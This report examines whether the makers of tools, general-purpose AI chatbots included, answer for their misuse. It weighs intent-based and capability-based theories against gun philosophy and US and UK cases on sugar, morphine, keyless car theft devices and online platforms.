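# Intent, capability and responsibility for tools: is general-purpose AI an ordinary tool?

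## Two tests for an ordinary tool

When someone does harm with a tool that someone else made or sold, law and ordinary morality both have to decide how far responsibility extends beyond the user. Courts and legislatures have worked through this question for guns, drugs, video recorders and hacking software. They now face it for general-purpose AI, meaning AI systems that can do many different tasks and were not built for any single one. Chatbots are the familiar example, and much of the argument about them depends on whether they are tools like any other.

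A burglar could use any of three tools to help break into the same house. The burglar could force a window with a kitchen knife, buy a device sold for opening other people's locks, or ask a chatbot how the lock works and how to tell whether the house is empty, then follow its answers. The householder's loss and the burglar's guilt are the same in each case, but the supplier's position differs. Hardly anyone would blame the knife maker, most people would blame the seller of the lock-opening device, and people would probably disagree about the company behind the chatbot.

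Two kinds of theory can explain why the knife and the device differ. On an *intent-based theory*, responsibility for harm done with a tool depends on what its user and its maker meant to do. The knife maker meant to equip kitchens, while the device seller meant to equip burglars. On a *capability-based theory*, responsibility depends on what the tool can do, or mostly does, whatever anyone intended. A knife mostly cuts food, while the device does nothing except defeat locks. Both theories lead to the same conclusions about these two objects, so people seldom need to say which one they hold. They can lead to different conclusions about the chatbot. Its provider (the company that makes it available) did not intend to help burglars, so it would usually not be responsible on an intent-based theory. On a capability-based theory, the answer depends on whether we judge the chatbot by what it can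 do, which includes coaching a burglar, or by what it mostly does, which is very different.

In this report, a tool is *ordinary* if its misuse is the user's fault and not the maker's, unless some further fact, such as advertising aimed at criminals, also puts the maker at fault. Two tests identify ordinary tools reasonably well. A tool passes the *user-intent test* if it does what its user intends, and the *primary-purpose test* if its main purpose is not harmful. The kitchen knife passes both. The lock-opening device passes the user-intent test, since it opens the lock the burglar chooses, but fails the primary-purpose test.

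The first test matters because, when a tool does only what its user intends, the harm results from the user's decision and little of it can be traced to anyone else. The second matters because the maker of a tool whose main purpose is harmless would have a reason to sell it even if no criminals bought it. No court has adopted the two tests as a doctrine. They are a provisional way to compare cases that arose under very different laws.

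Officials do sometimes talk in similar terms. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, gave a speech about digital assets in which he said that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent" should generally not answer for other people's misuse. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, treats the remark as a sign of how prosecutors may approach AI companies. Galeotti named two conditions, a neutral tool and an innocent developer, and did not say what follows when only one of them holds. (Whether any artefact is neutral is itself contested, most familiarly in the argument over guns.)

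### Intent, knowledge and capability

People who say that a maker "intended" some harm often mean something else. A burglary committed with a tool involves four facts: what the burglar meant to do, what the tool's maker meant to do, what the maker knew, and what the tool could do. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

The user's intent is usually the hardest thing for a supplier to see. A person asking how to open a lock may be a burglar, a locksmith's apprentice or a tenant who has lost a key, and all three may use the same words. Anthropic acknowledges in its published constitution for its Claude models that Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with.

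A maker's intent differs from a maker's knowledge. Anyone who sells enough kitchen knives knows that a few will be used in stabbings, but does not want that to happen. The U.S. Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), a case about an Iowa business that sold bongs and cocaine kits. The Court reasoned that a seller's purpose is to sell the product, and that the seller is indifferent to what happens afterwards. If the law required sellers to intend that customers take drugs, a dealer in cocaine kits could escape conviction by showing that indifference. The Court therefore required only that the seller know that customers in general are likely to use the goods with illegal drugs, not what any particular customer will do.

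Under other laws, knowledge is not enough. In 2014 US prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned it. They dropped the case four days into the trial. In another case, prosecutors convicted three officers of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, at trial, and two others pleaded guilty. Backpage's staff had rewritten advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Just Security attributes the different outcomes to purpose, because Backpage shaped its service around the crime while FedEx gave suspect pharmacies the same service as everyone else. The FedEx case is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the Justice Department never explained why it dropped the case, and there was also evidence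 that drug enforcement agents had never told the company to stop shipping.

Capability concerns what a tool adds to what a person could already do. In January 2025, a man who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. In *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, Lazzaro (2025) pointed out that the information ChatGPT drew on was already on the internet, but did not think this was a complete defence of the chatbot. Other people had used the AI video tool Runway to insert cartoon characters into footage of mass shootings. A skilled editor could have made the same clips with older software, but Runway's users only had to write a sentence. Two tools that can produce the same outputs can therefore give a beginner quite different capabilities.

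### What "primary purpose" means

The primary-purpose test is easy to apply to a kitchen knife, but for other tools the result can depend on which evidence one uses, such as the maker's intent, the design, the marketing or the actual use. Suppose an engineer invents a lock-opening device for locksmiths. Its mechanism works on any door, a retailer advertises it on a forum for thieves, and most buyers are hobbyists who open their own padlocks. An observer could call its primary purpose harmless based on the engineer's intent, undetermined based on the design, criminal based on the marketing, or recreational based on the actual use.

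*Posters 'N' Things* is largely about this problem. Congress had defined drug paraphernalia as items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that "designed for use" referred to features that the manufacturer designed, whatever the seller knew or intended. A bong counts because its only other uses are contrived, such as holding flowers. "Primarily intended" was harder to interpret because Congress had not said whose intention mattered. The Court noted that it could be the intention of manufacturers, distributors, retailers, buyers or users. The majority decided that the phrase meant an item's likely use by customers generally, rather than the intention of anyone in particular.

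Even so, the majority had to consider marketing, because Congress had told courts to look at the instructions that come with an item and the way a shop displays it. Scales and razor blades are not paraphernalia as a class, but on the majority's reading, those in a particular shop can become paraphernalia because of how the shop displays and sells them. Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, wanted to go further and let the seller's own intent suffice. In his view, a druggist who sells a drinking straw and explains how to take drugs with it has sold paraphernalia. The majority worried about where this might lead, and rejected any rule under which a box of paper clips would become paraphernalia because one customer remarked that they would make good holders for a marijuana cigarette. All nine justices agreed that the shop's owner was guilty, though they disagreed about what counts as an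 item's purpose.

There is a similar disagreement about the nearest modern relatives of the lock-opening device, the gadgets that thieves use on cars with keyless entry. Some relay the signal of a key inside the house, and others imitate the key. The chief executive of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-security and safety centre, said their only purpose was to steal vehicles, according to Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026). But a House of Commons committee heard that they "have few legitimate uses" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the Home Office accepted that they had some, according to Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last*.

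Parliament drew on both theories in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Possessing or supplying such a device is an offence if the circumstances give rise to a reasonable suspicion that someone will use it in vehicle crime. Accused people have a defence if they neither intended nor suspected such a use. They need only produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This offence was not yet in force in late July 2026. For SIM farms, which fraudsters use to send messages in bulk, the Act starts from capability. Possessing a device that can use five or more SIM cards for calls or texts is illegal unless its owner proves a good reason or lawful authority.

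### Blame and liability

Lawyers distinguish *direct* liability, for committing a wrong, from *secondary* liability, for helping or encouraging someone else to commit one. A burglar is directly liable for the burglary. The supplier of the burglar's tools normally risks only secondary liability, unless something a tool did counts as the supplier's own act. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

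The main form of secondary liability in criminal law, *aiding and abetting*, is based almost entirely on intent. It applies to a person who takes an active step to further a crime and intends to help bring it about. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough, and an ordinary merchant does not become liable just by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.

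*Negligence* needs no bad intent. A company is negligent if it fails to take the care that a reasonable company would take against a foreseeable harm, and someone it owed that care to suffers as a result. *Product liability* depends even less on anyone's state of mind and more on the product itself. A maker can be liable because the product left the factory with a fault, had an unreasonably dangerous design, or lacked a needed warning, and for some of these claims the injured person does not have to show carelessness. A knife is not defective for being sharp, though it may be if the handle snaps. Since a dangerous power is not automatically a defect, neither doctrine is exactly a capability-based theory, but both give much more weight to what the tool does.

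Criminal law also punishes some people who meant no harm but were *reckless*, meaning that they consciously disregarded a serious risk. Indiana prosecutors accused Ford of recklessness after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, arguing that Ford's executives had known of the design flaw. The jury acquitted the company.

Moral blame only loosely follows these legal lines. It comes in degrees, while a court generally has to find a defendant liable or not. Anthropic considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, but allows that both may have behaved wrongly in some sense. The teacher might deserve some blame without having broken any law. Legislatures also shield people from liability for reasons unrelated to blame. Mexico's underlying complaint was that the gun makers had not taken reasonable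 care, but Congress had barred most suits of that kind, so Mexico had to argue aiding and abetting instead. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that responsible manufacturers might well put more controls on their dealers, but declining to do so did not by itself make a manufacturer an accomplice. Liability can also arise without blame, as when a careful maker has to pay for a fault that no inspection would have caught.

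### Where general-purpose AI fits

A kitchen knife also has many uses, so that alone does not make general-purpose AI unusual. But a knife's uses are all kinds of cutting, and people can infer them from the blade. Just Security lists drafting legal briefs, composing music, designing buildings and writing working computer code among the things a generative system can do. Such a system acquires its abilities by learning patterns from enormous collections of data, and some of these abilities surprise its creators.

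The primary-purpose test is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The maker wants it to be useful in general, its design does not point to any particular task, and its marketing covers nearly everything. Its pattern of use is the sum of whatever all its users want, and it is debatable whether a large number of harmless uses should excuse the harmful ones. The provider can also know more about how the tool is used. A knife maker never sees the knife after the sale, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot can monitor what people type into it. The company may see a question a burglar would ask, but it still cannot be sure that the person asking is a burglar.

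The user-intent test is harder to apply to general-purpose AI because the system produces its own answers and, increasingly, takes its own actions. The burglar decides to ask about the lock, but the chatbot may reply with steps the burglar had not thought of, make mistakes or refuse, and its makers cannot fully foresee which. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Lazzaro in January 2025 that "we can't predict what outputs they will produce", and that techniques for keeping the systems safe were still limited and brittle. The test is even harder to apply when a system acts. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They instead charged the nearest human user, a backup driver who had been watching a streaming service but had not intended the death.

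Refusals are another problem for the user-intent test. Providers build in *safeguards*, measures that make a system refuse, limit or report harmful use. A chatbot that refuses to help the burglar is not doing what its user intends, and most people would approve of the refusal. Read literally, the test therefore ranks a system with good safeguards below one that obeys everybody. Providers also don't always describe their systems as tools. Anthropic writes that Claude and its successors might help civilization by acting "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant".

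In criminal law, at least, these peculiarities tend to protect the companies. Just Security notes that generative AI's unpredictability arguably shields developers from direct liability, because they did not knowingly cause the particular harm, and that its many lawful uses make it hard to prove the intent required for secondary liability. There could then be a victim but nobody to punish. That could be a gap in the law or the right outcome, depending on whether a general-purpose AI system can pass both tests, as the kitchen knife does, and on who should answer for the harm if it cannot.

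## Guns and the claim that artefacts are neutral

The idea that only the user deserves blame for a tool's misuse is most familiar from the argument over guns. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, opposes gun control with the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. Philosophers call the general idea behind this slogan the *value-neutrality thesis*. On this view, artefacts (objects people make for a purpose, such as knives, bridges and guns) are neither good nor bad in themselves, and only people's uses of them can be. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, while many engineers take it for granted. The thesis matters for the primary-purpose test because if no artefact can be good or bad, a "harmful purpose" must belong to a person rather than the tool.

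### Pitt's argument

Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, gave the fullest defence of the thesis in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the slogan. By a value he means somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates what they do. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. If an artefact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
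2. Nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step by asking his reader to find a value in the plans for a road bridge. The clearance is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and the finished bridge is stone and pavement. He adds that different people see different values in the same object. Virginia Tech's football stadium may stand for prestige to the university's president and for a professional career to a player, and Pitt sees no way to decide whose value the stadium contains.

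As an example of the "trivial sense", suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by an established method or by a cheaper one with a shorter record. In deciding how sure they must be that the cheaper method is safe, they weigh safety against cost. Pitt accepts that the ceiling reflects that judgment, but he thinks we learn nothing specific about ceilings from this, because all human decisions involve values.

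Pitt thinks the slogan is true. "Machines don't make you do anything", he writes, and someone who shoots a person chose to use the gun that way. He suspects that people who find values in technology are looking for something other than themselves to blame. He denies that a gun contains any value, even when its designer had a definite purpose in mind, but he does not deny that designers make value judgments when they pursue their purposes. So even if Pitt is right that the gun is not to blame, the company that made it still could be.

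### Values that outlast the designer

Miller rejects both premises. He argues that requiring values to be identifiable confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. Some cities fit benches with high bars between the seats to stop homeless people from lying down. The bars work better because most passers-by never notice what they are for.

He also thinks people can often identify values in artefacts, and he offers a rule for doing so. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps are a grim example. They had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and no way to keep one person's ashes apart from another's, and a designer of ordinary crematoria would have had no reason to build them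 like that.

The last condition matters for guns. Sport shooters, hunters and soldiers all need a barrel and a trigger, so those parts have plenty of justifications. A mechanism that keeps firing while the trigger is held down has few outside war, although some people enjoy using it at shooting ranges. Under Miller's rule, a machine gun could therefore count as value-laden even if guns in general do not.

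Miller answers Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last. His main example comes from Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses to keep Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. The bridges remained after American attitudes to segregation changed. Several scholars dispute Winner's history, and Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument. The New York subway is an example that doesn't depend on a disputed motive. Its builders did not plan for disabled passengers, and making it accessible now would mean digging up much of it.

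With guns, the design lasts longer than any particular weapon. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented the AK-47 in 1946 and said sixty years later that he had done it to protect his country, and that seeing peaceful people killed with it distressed him. The philosopher John Forge points out in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that the rifles North Vietnamese soldiers carried have probably rusted away by now, but anyone with the materials and skills can make more from the same design. This differs slightly from the durability Miller describes. If Winner is right, Moses's bridges went on doing what Moses wanted. Kalashnikov wanted to defend the Soviet Union, but the capability that outlasted him suited his country's enemies equally well.

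### Acts that a gun makes easier

Another objection to neutrality does not depend on artefacts containing values. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, considers a version of the neutrality thesis about consequences, which holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or act in ignorance. A preference is vicious if we may condemn someone just for having it. This version is hard to refute. Even the gas chambers might count as neutral, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

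Morrow replies that inventions reduce the money, time, effort or emotional strain it takes to do something, and that people then do more of it. A new high-speed train may lead a theatre lover to choose Broadway over her local company, although her tastes have not changed. The same mechanism can lead a fishing community to empty a large fishery. This would be a struggle with traditional gear but is easy with industrial gear, and each crew has a reason to keep fishing because the others will. Everyone ends up worse off, even though nobody had a preference we would condemn.

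Someone who shoots an innocent person usually has a vicious preference, unlike someone who overfishes. Morrow suggests a way to extend his model to people who are tempted to do wrong but reluctant. He adds a penalty for acting badly, which represents conscience, and the person acts badly only if doing so is still worth more to them than holding back. To use invented numbers, suppose a man would gain 10 from attacking an enemy, less 6 for effort and risk and 3 for conscience, while leaving the enemy alone is worth 2 to him. He holds back, because attacking is worth only 1. If a gun reduces the effort and risk to 4, attacking is worth 3 and he attacks, even though he hates his enemy no more than before and his conscience is no weaker.

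Weapons can also create a collective problem for people who mean no harm. Morrow counts nuclear arms as an example because the great powers are more likely to all perish if every one of them builds the weapons, yet any one country could gain by being the only one to build them. Neighbours who buy pistols because they fear each other's pistols might be in a similar position.

John Danaher discussed Morrow's paper in a 2017 article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and applied its general point to guns. He argued that guns greatly raise the chance of one particular kind of death, even if they do not do the killing themselves. He was less sure that Morrow had found blameless users, since a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and carries on seems to deserve some censure. Danaher also noted that if technology can incline people towards bad acts, it can incline them towards good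 ones, which for guns might include self-defence.

Some critics go further and think that a gun changes its owner. Santa Clara University's *time to re think a bad slogan* accepts that people do the killing but argues that guns can "habituate" them to it, by shaping their emotions and values so that they are inclined to act in certain ways. Miller is wary of arguments based on how a gun feels. The M-16 he carried for about three years in a non-combat military job felt to him like a heavy broomstick. The writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. The argument that a gun makes killing quicker and safer for the killer avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how the gun feels.

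Pitt could accept nearly all of this. A person who shoots still chooses to shoot, even if fewer people would have chosen to kill with only a knife to hand. But the argument weakens the slogan's use against gun control, because the number of killings can depend on the tools available even if every killer is fully to blame. Only figures on deaths can settle how large the effect is. This argument is also the most natural support for a capability-based theory.

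### Politics built into an artefact

Winner's claim was about particular bridges, and other low bridges may have nothing to do with race. He recognised that a whole type of technology might also be political. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg of Simon Fraser University, makes that stronger claim about guns. In feudal Japan the upper class learned swordsmanship from childhood, and it ruled because it was better at fighting. A gun let an untrained commoner kill a samurai. The Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of the gun makers, and the country stayed largely closed for about 250 years. Soon after it reopened, a citizen army with rifles put down a samurai rebellion.

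Americans on the western frontier called guns "equalizers" for the same reason. But Feenberg's own history makes it doubtful that equality is built into the gun. Europeans with early machine guns could hold off hundreds of Zulu warriors, which made colonial rule possible, and the advantage shrank once weapons became cheap. A good rifle cost about $40 during the American Civil War, many months' wages for an unskilled worker, while an AK-47 in an African war zone has sold for about $30. Guns do have a political effect, but whether they spread power or concentrate it depends on how many people can get them, and so on prices and laws as well as design.

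### Which claims about neutrality survive

*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) separates several claims that people may be making when they call technology neutral. The strong claim, which Pitt defends, is that no artefact could ever embody a moral value. One possible counterexample would refute it, so it does not matter much whether Winner was right about Moses. A weaker claim is that artefacts embody conflicting values that cancel out. A further question is whether "technology" means a single object or the whole system around it, including the people who run it.

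Heyndels thinks Miller was right to reject Pitt's argument but gave the wrong reasons. The bars on a bench may be hard to notice, Heyndels argues, but anyone who investigates can find out what they are for, so they meet Pitt's requirement that values be identifiable. Heyndels thinks Pitt's mistake was to look for values in a purely physical description. A list of a hammer's weight, shape and material also leaves out that it is for driving nails. These properties alone do not explain how a hammer could be a bad one, because a piece of metal and wood can be good or bad at something only if it has a function.

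Researchers routinely identify functions, as when biologists work out what an organ does or historians search archives for what a planner wanted. If they find that an artefact's intended function was morally bad and that most of its actual uses match it, Heyndels thinks we may say that the artefact embodies a bad value. A sea dike embodies a good value in the same way. The value can change when later uses mostly depart from the original intention. Artefacts can also embody bad values that nobody intended, as with an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

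Pitt could reply that a historian who opens an archive finds out what a person intended. On Heyndels's account, two physically identical rifles could embody different values if one was made for deer hunters and the other for a death squad, even though no test on the rifles would tell them apart. It is then partly a choice of words whether the value is "in" the second rifle or only in its history. Either way, we would condemn the same act, making a rifle for a death squad.

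The strong claim still looks false if purposes are part of what makes an object an artefact. It is even harder to defend for whole systems, because they include people, who have values. Heyndels doubts that anyone could add up conflicting values, or that they would always cancel out, but he does not refute the weaker claim. The modest claim that some artefacts are neutral remains defensible, since critics of the thesis never had to deny it. The claim that responsibility belongs to people, which Heyndels holds, also remains defensible.

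### What a gun is for

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, explain what an artefact is for through *use plans*. A use plan is a series of actions taken with an object to reach a goal, such as filling a kettle, switching it on and pouring the water to make tea. Designers work out a plan along with the object and pass it on through instructions, advertising or training. Users can also invent their own plans, which may be perfectly sensible.

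Forge starts from the designer too, but he ranks an artefact's purposes. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he defines the *primary purpose* as what the designer designs the artefact to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or otherwise harm people. A *derivative purpose* depends on the primary one, such as stopping an incident by the mere threat of the rifle. A *secondary purpose* is accidental, such as putting a long-stemmed flower in the barrel to cheer up a barracks.

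The plan that comes with a target pistol is to shoot at a paper target and score points. A murderer who uses the pistol follows a different plan, so Forge's scheme classes the killing as a secondary purpose, like the flower. This is odd, because every pistol maker knows that a bullet that goes through paper also goes through a person. Jai Galliott, Forge's opponent in the debate, is more careful here, and excuses designers for secondary uses they could not have anticipated.

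Hunting rifles are made to kill animals. Forge calls weapons the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill, but he must mean killing people, because mousetraps kill too. *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (Forge 2009) treats spraying bacteria on gypsy moths as the good purpose of a technique that could also spread anthrax. If killing moths can be a good primary purpose, killing deer for food might be one as well. Opponents of hunting will disagree, and no fact about the rifle will settle that disagreement.

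A machine gun is for shooting people on either account, but the accounts differ over deterrence. An army may post one at a border and never fire it, and the maker might say that it exists to keep the peace. Houkes and Vermaas's account allows this, since a plan can have deterrence as its goal and firing as a last resort. For Forge, deterrence is only a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the gun can kill. Deterrence also depends on circumstances that no designer controls. After the Cold War, for example, the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had deterred the Warsaw Pact and used them in the Gulf Wars.

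All three guns pass the user-intent test, since each fires where its user points it. The target pistol passes the primary-purpose test, the machine gun fails it, and the hunting rifle passes if hunting is acceptable. Neither account makes a general-purpose chatbot much easier to classify. Its provider offers hardly any plan for using it beyond typing a request. Under Forge's scheme, coaching a burglar is part of the chatbot's primary purpose if it is meant to answer whatever people ask, but secondary if it is meant to help with legitimate tasks.

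### From a neutral object to an innocent maker

Miller observes that weapons companies and dealers use the claim that artefacts are neutral to disclaim responsibility, saying they merely provide tools. This argument works only if makers answer solely for the values contained in their products, and that is false. If a customer tells a shopkeeper that he is going to stab his neighbour and the shopkeeper sells him a kitchen knife, the shopkeeper has done something terrible, even though the knife is as neutral as an artefact can be.

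Someone who believes artefacts are neutral can still blame the people who make them. *All Technology is Value-neutral* defends the neutrality thesis and then scrutinises the makers of technologies as well as their users. The engineers Pitt describes, who weigh safety against cost, can be blamed if they weigh them badly, and so can a company whose pistol fires when dropped.

Forge's *means principle* explains the shopkeeper's fault: nobody may knowingly supply the means of harming people unless the harm itself is justified. He wrote it for a weapons researcher who points out that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. The principle depends on what the supplier knows and what the buyer can do with the goods, and it applies whether or not the goods contain any values. (Lawsuits against gun makers often turn on the same kind of knowledge.)

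The extent of a designer's responsibility is less clear. Forge holds designers responsible for providing a means to kill, but not for every killing. He does not blame Paul Mauser for the massacres that German death squads carried out in the Soviet Union with a carbine Mauser had designed over forty years earlier, in 1898. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim, in the same exchange, that Kalashnikov was partly responsible for the suppression of dissent in East Germany in 1953, which Kalashnikov could not have foreseen either.

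Forge concludes that a moral person should not design weapons at all. He argues that Soviet factories were right to supply T-34 tanks against the Nazis, but the design outlasted the war, and Soviet forces used the same model against Hungarians in 1956. Galliott finds this conclusion too demanding. He wants degrees of responsibility, and he thinks a conscientious designer may do more good by staying in the job, for instance by building weapons that recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort the strike. He adds that cars kill people too, and society regulates them without condemning their designers. Forge answers that cars are not made for killing, and that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy. His reply relies heavily on that last claim, which many people would reject, but the means principle does not need it. Forge's earlier paper, *The Morality of weapons research*, treats the duty not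 to provide the means to harm as less than absolute.

Rejecting neutrality also does not imply that inventors should be liable for every effect of their inventions. Morrow rejects neutrality but does not draw that conclusion. Nobody can predict how people will use a technology decades later, in combination with others that do not exist yet, and engineers who feared punishment for every misuse might stop inventing. Heyndels agrees that designers may not know what harm they cause, but thinks that some of this ignorance is culpable, and that people who create new technologies for very large numbers of users have a heavy responsibility to find out what could go wrong.

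## Sugar, morphine and guns: when a seller's knowledge counts as purpose

A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has said whom he plans to attack is an easy case. Most suppliers know less, or know only that some of their customers are criminals, and judges then have to decide whether a seller who knew about a crime also wanted it to happen. American courts worked out much of their answer in two cases from the 1940s, one about sugar and one about morphine.

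### Sugar for illegal stills

In 1937 and 1938 about twenty-two illegal stills operated within fifty miles of Utica, New York. Local merchants supplied the sugar, yeast and cans the distillers needed. Appeals judge Learned Hand set out the quantities in his Second Circuit opinion in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Joseph Falcone, a sugar wholesaler, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags in six and a half months and sold them to three grocery firms, which supplied the distillers. Alberico, a partner in one of those firms, bought over half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937. He bought very little after officials raided the stills in April, then bought large amounts again when the stills restarted in September.

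Prosecutors charged sixty-eight people with *conspiracy*, which means agreeing to commit a crime and then doing something to carry it out. A jury convicted five of the suppliers, but the Second Circuit reversed those convictions. Hand assumed that the suppliers knew where their goods were going, but held that this knowledge does not make a seller of goods "in themselves innocent" a conspirator with the buyer. He reasoned that the suppliers had merely failed to give up a normally lawful business. In his view, a seller has to promote the buyer's crime and make it his own to become a conspirator.

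In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result for a narrower reason. The evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew their customers were distilling, not that they knew the distillers were conspiring with one another, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing it exists. Prosecutors had not charged the suppliers with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not decide whether a grocer who knows the sugar will be used to make liquor is an accomplice to making it.

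### Morphine by mail

Three years later a drug wholesaler, the Direct Sales Company, tried to use *Falcone* as a defence. It sold by post from Buffalo, New York, to customers including John Tate, a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. In the second half of 1939 the company sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which was 25 to 30 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed in a year. Tate sold it to addicts and dealers.

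In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with a doctor who bought morphine from it. The evidence included more than the quantities he bought. Direct Sales gave 50% discounts on narcotics and for some time listed morphine in lots of up to 5,000 tablets, while many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. About 27% of 204 convicted doctors had been its customers, although doctors could choose from more than 1,350 wholesalers.

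After the warning, Direct Sales stopped listing the largest lots but kept selling 1,000 tablets at a time. In 1939 Tate ordered 1,000 half-grain and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form. The company sent him the 1,000 and told him to reorder the rest on a separate form. It attached a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate his needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000.

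The company argued that it had sold only to a registered doctor who used the official order forms, so what he did with the drugs was not its concern. The Court answered that, on this view, a wholesaler could lawfully contract to supply a doctor's illegal drug sales, provided the doctor filled in the forms.

### What the goods prove about the seller

The Court treated the two cases differently mainly because the goods were different. It reasoned that people can put any article to criminal use, but not all articles have "the same susceptibility to harmful and illegal use". It contrasted toy pistols and hunting rifles with machine guns, whose normal private buyers were gangsters. Similarly, addicts were the normal buyers of morphine outside licensed trade.

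How much a seller can infer from a large order depends on what share of the customers who place such orders are breaking the law. A grocer whose customer doubles an order for sugar may be supplying a still, but may also be supplying a bakery. To use invented numbers, if 3 in every 100 customers who double their orders are distillers, the grocer can infer very little about any one of them from the larger order. But if 95 in every 100 country doctors who order a thousand morphine tablets a week are supplying addicts, the wholesaler can be nearly certain that any one of them is doing so.

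The goods also affect what we can infer about the seller's aims. Advertising and discounts can create lawful demand for sugar but little for morphine, because cheap tablets do not increase the number of patients in pain. A company that pushes morphine sales far beyond medical need can therefore expect its extra profit to come from illegal use. The Court concluded that Direct Sales not only knew about Tate's business but had joined "both mind and hand" with him.

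This is still formally an intent-based theory. Direct Sales was guilty because it intended to further Tate's crimes, and a wholesaler that sold the same drug in ordinary amounts would have been innocent. But the Court could infer that intent only by considering what morphine does and who buys it, so the drug's capability served as evidence of intent. The company was guilty because of how it sold morphine, even though morphine passes both tests for an ordinary tool. It does what its user intends, and its main purpose is to relieve pain.

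How susceptible a product is to illegal use depends partly on the law. The Court relied on morphine's inherent capacity for harm and on Congress's restrictions on its sale. Without registration and order forms, it would have been harder to tell an illegal buyer from an ambitious legal one. A legislature can change what a seller's knowledge proves by regulating the product.

In a footnote, however, the Court said that a few casual sales of restricted goods by someone indifferent to the buyer's illegal purpose might not amount to conspiracy. A longer series of sales, made with knowledge of that purpose, might not either if the seller did nothing to stimulate them.

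### Services open to everyone

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal law that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them.

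In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim. The justices accepted that, if the family's allegations were true, the companies knew they were playing some part in ISIS's activities. But the companies were liable only if they had also consciously and culpably participated in the nightclub attack itself. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms or that the gunman had used them. ISIS had uploaded its videos as any other user could.

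The Court compared the platforms with mobile phones and email. People do not normally regard a phone company as an accomplice to a drug deal its customers arrange by phone, even if its conference-call feature made the deal easier. The recommendation algorithms did not amount to special help either, because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, law professor Eugene Volokh approves of the result but acknowledges that judges could have read the statute more broadly, since the provider of a standard service may know that it is substantially helping a criminal.

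The Court described several facts that might have changed the result. A company might provide a routine service in an unusual way, or sell goods so dangerous that supplying them to terrorists would itself count as aiding a foreseeable attack, and here the Court cited *Direct Sales*. A platform might also deliberately promote a particular terrorist group's posts. When a company's help is this direct, plaintiffs may be able to win with weaker evidence about its state of mind, because courts weigh the two together. A legal duty to remove ISIS's posts would have made the claim stronger, but the Court said that even breaching it would not have made these companies accomplices to the attack.

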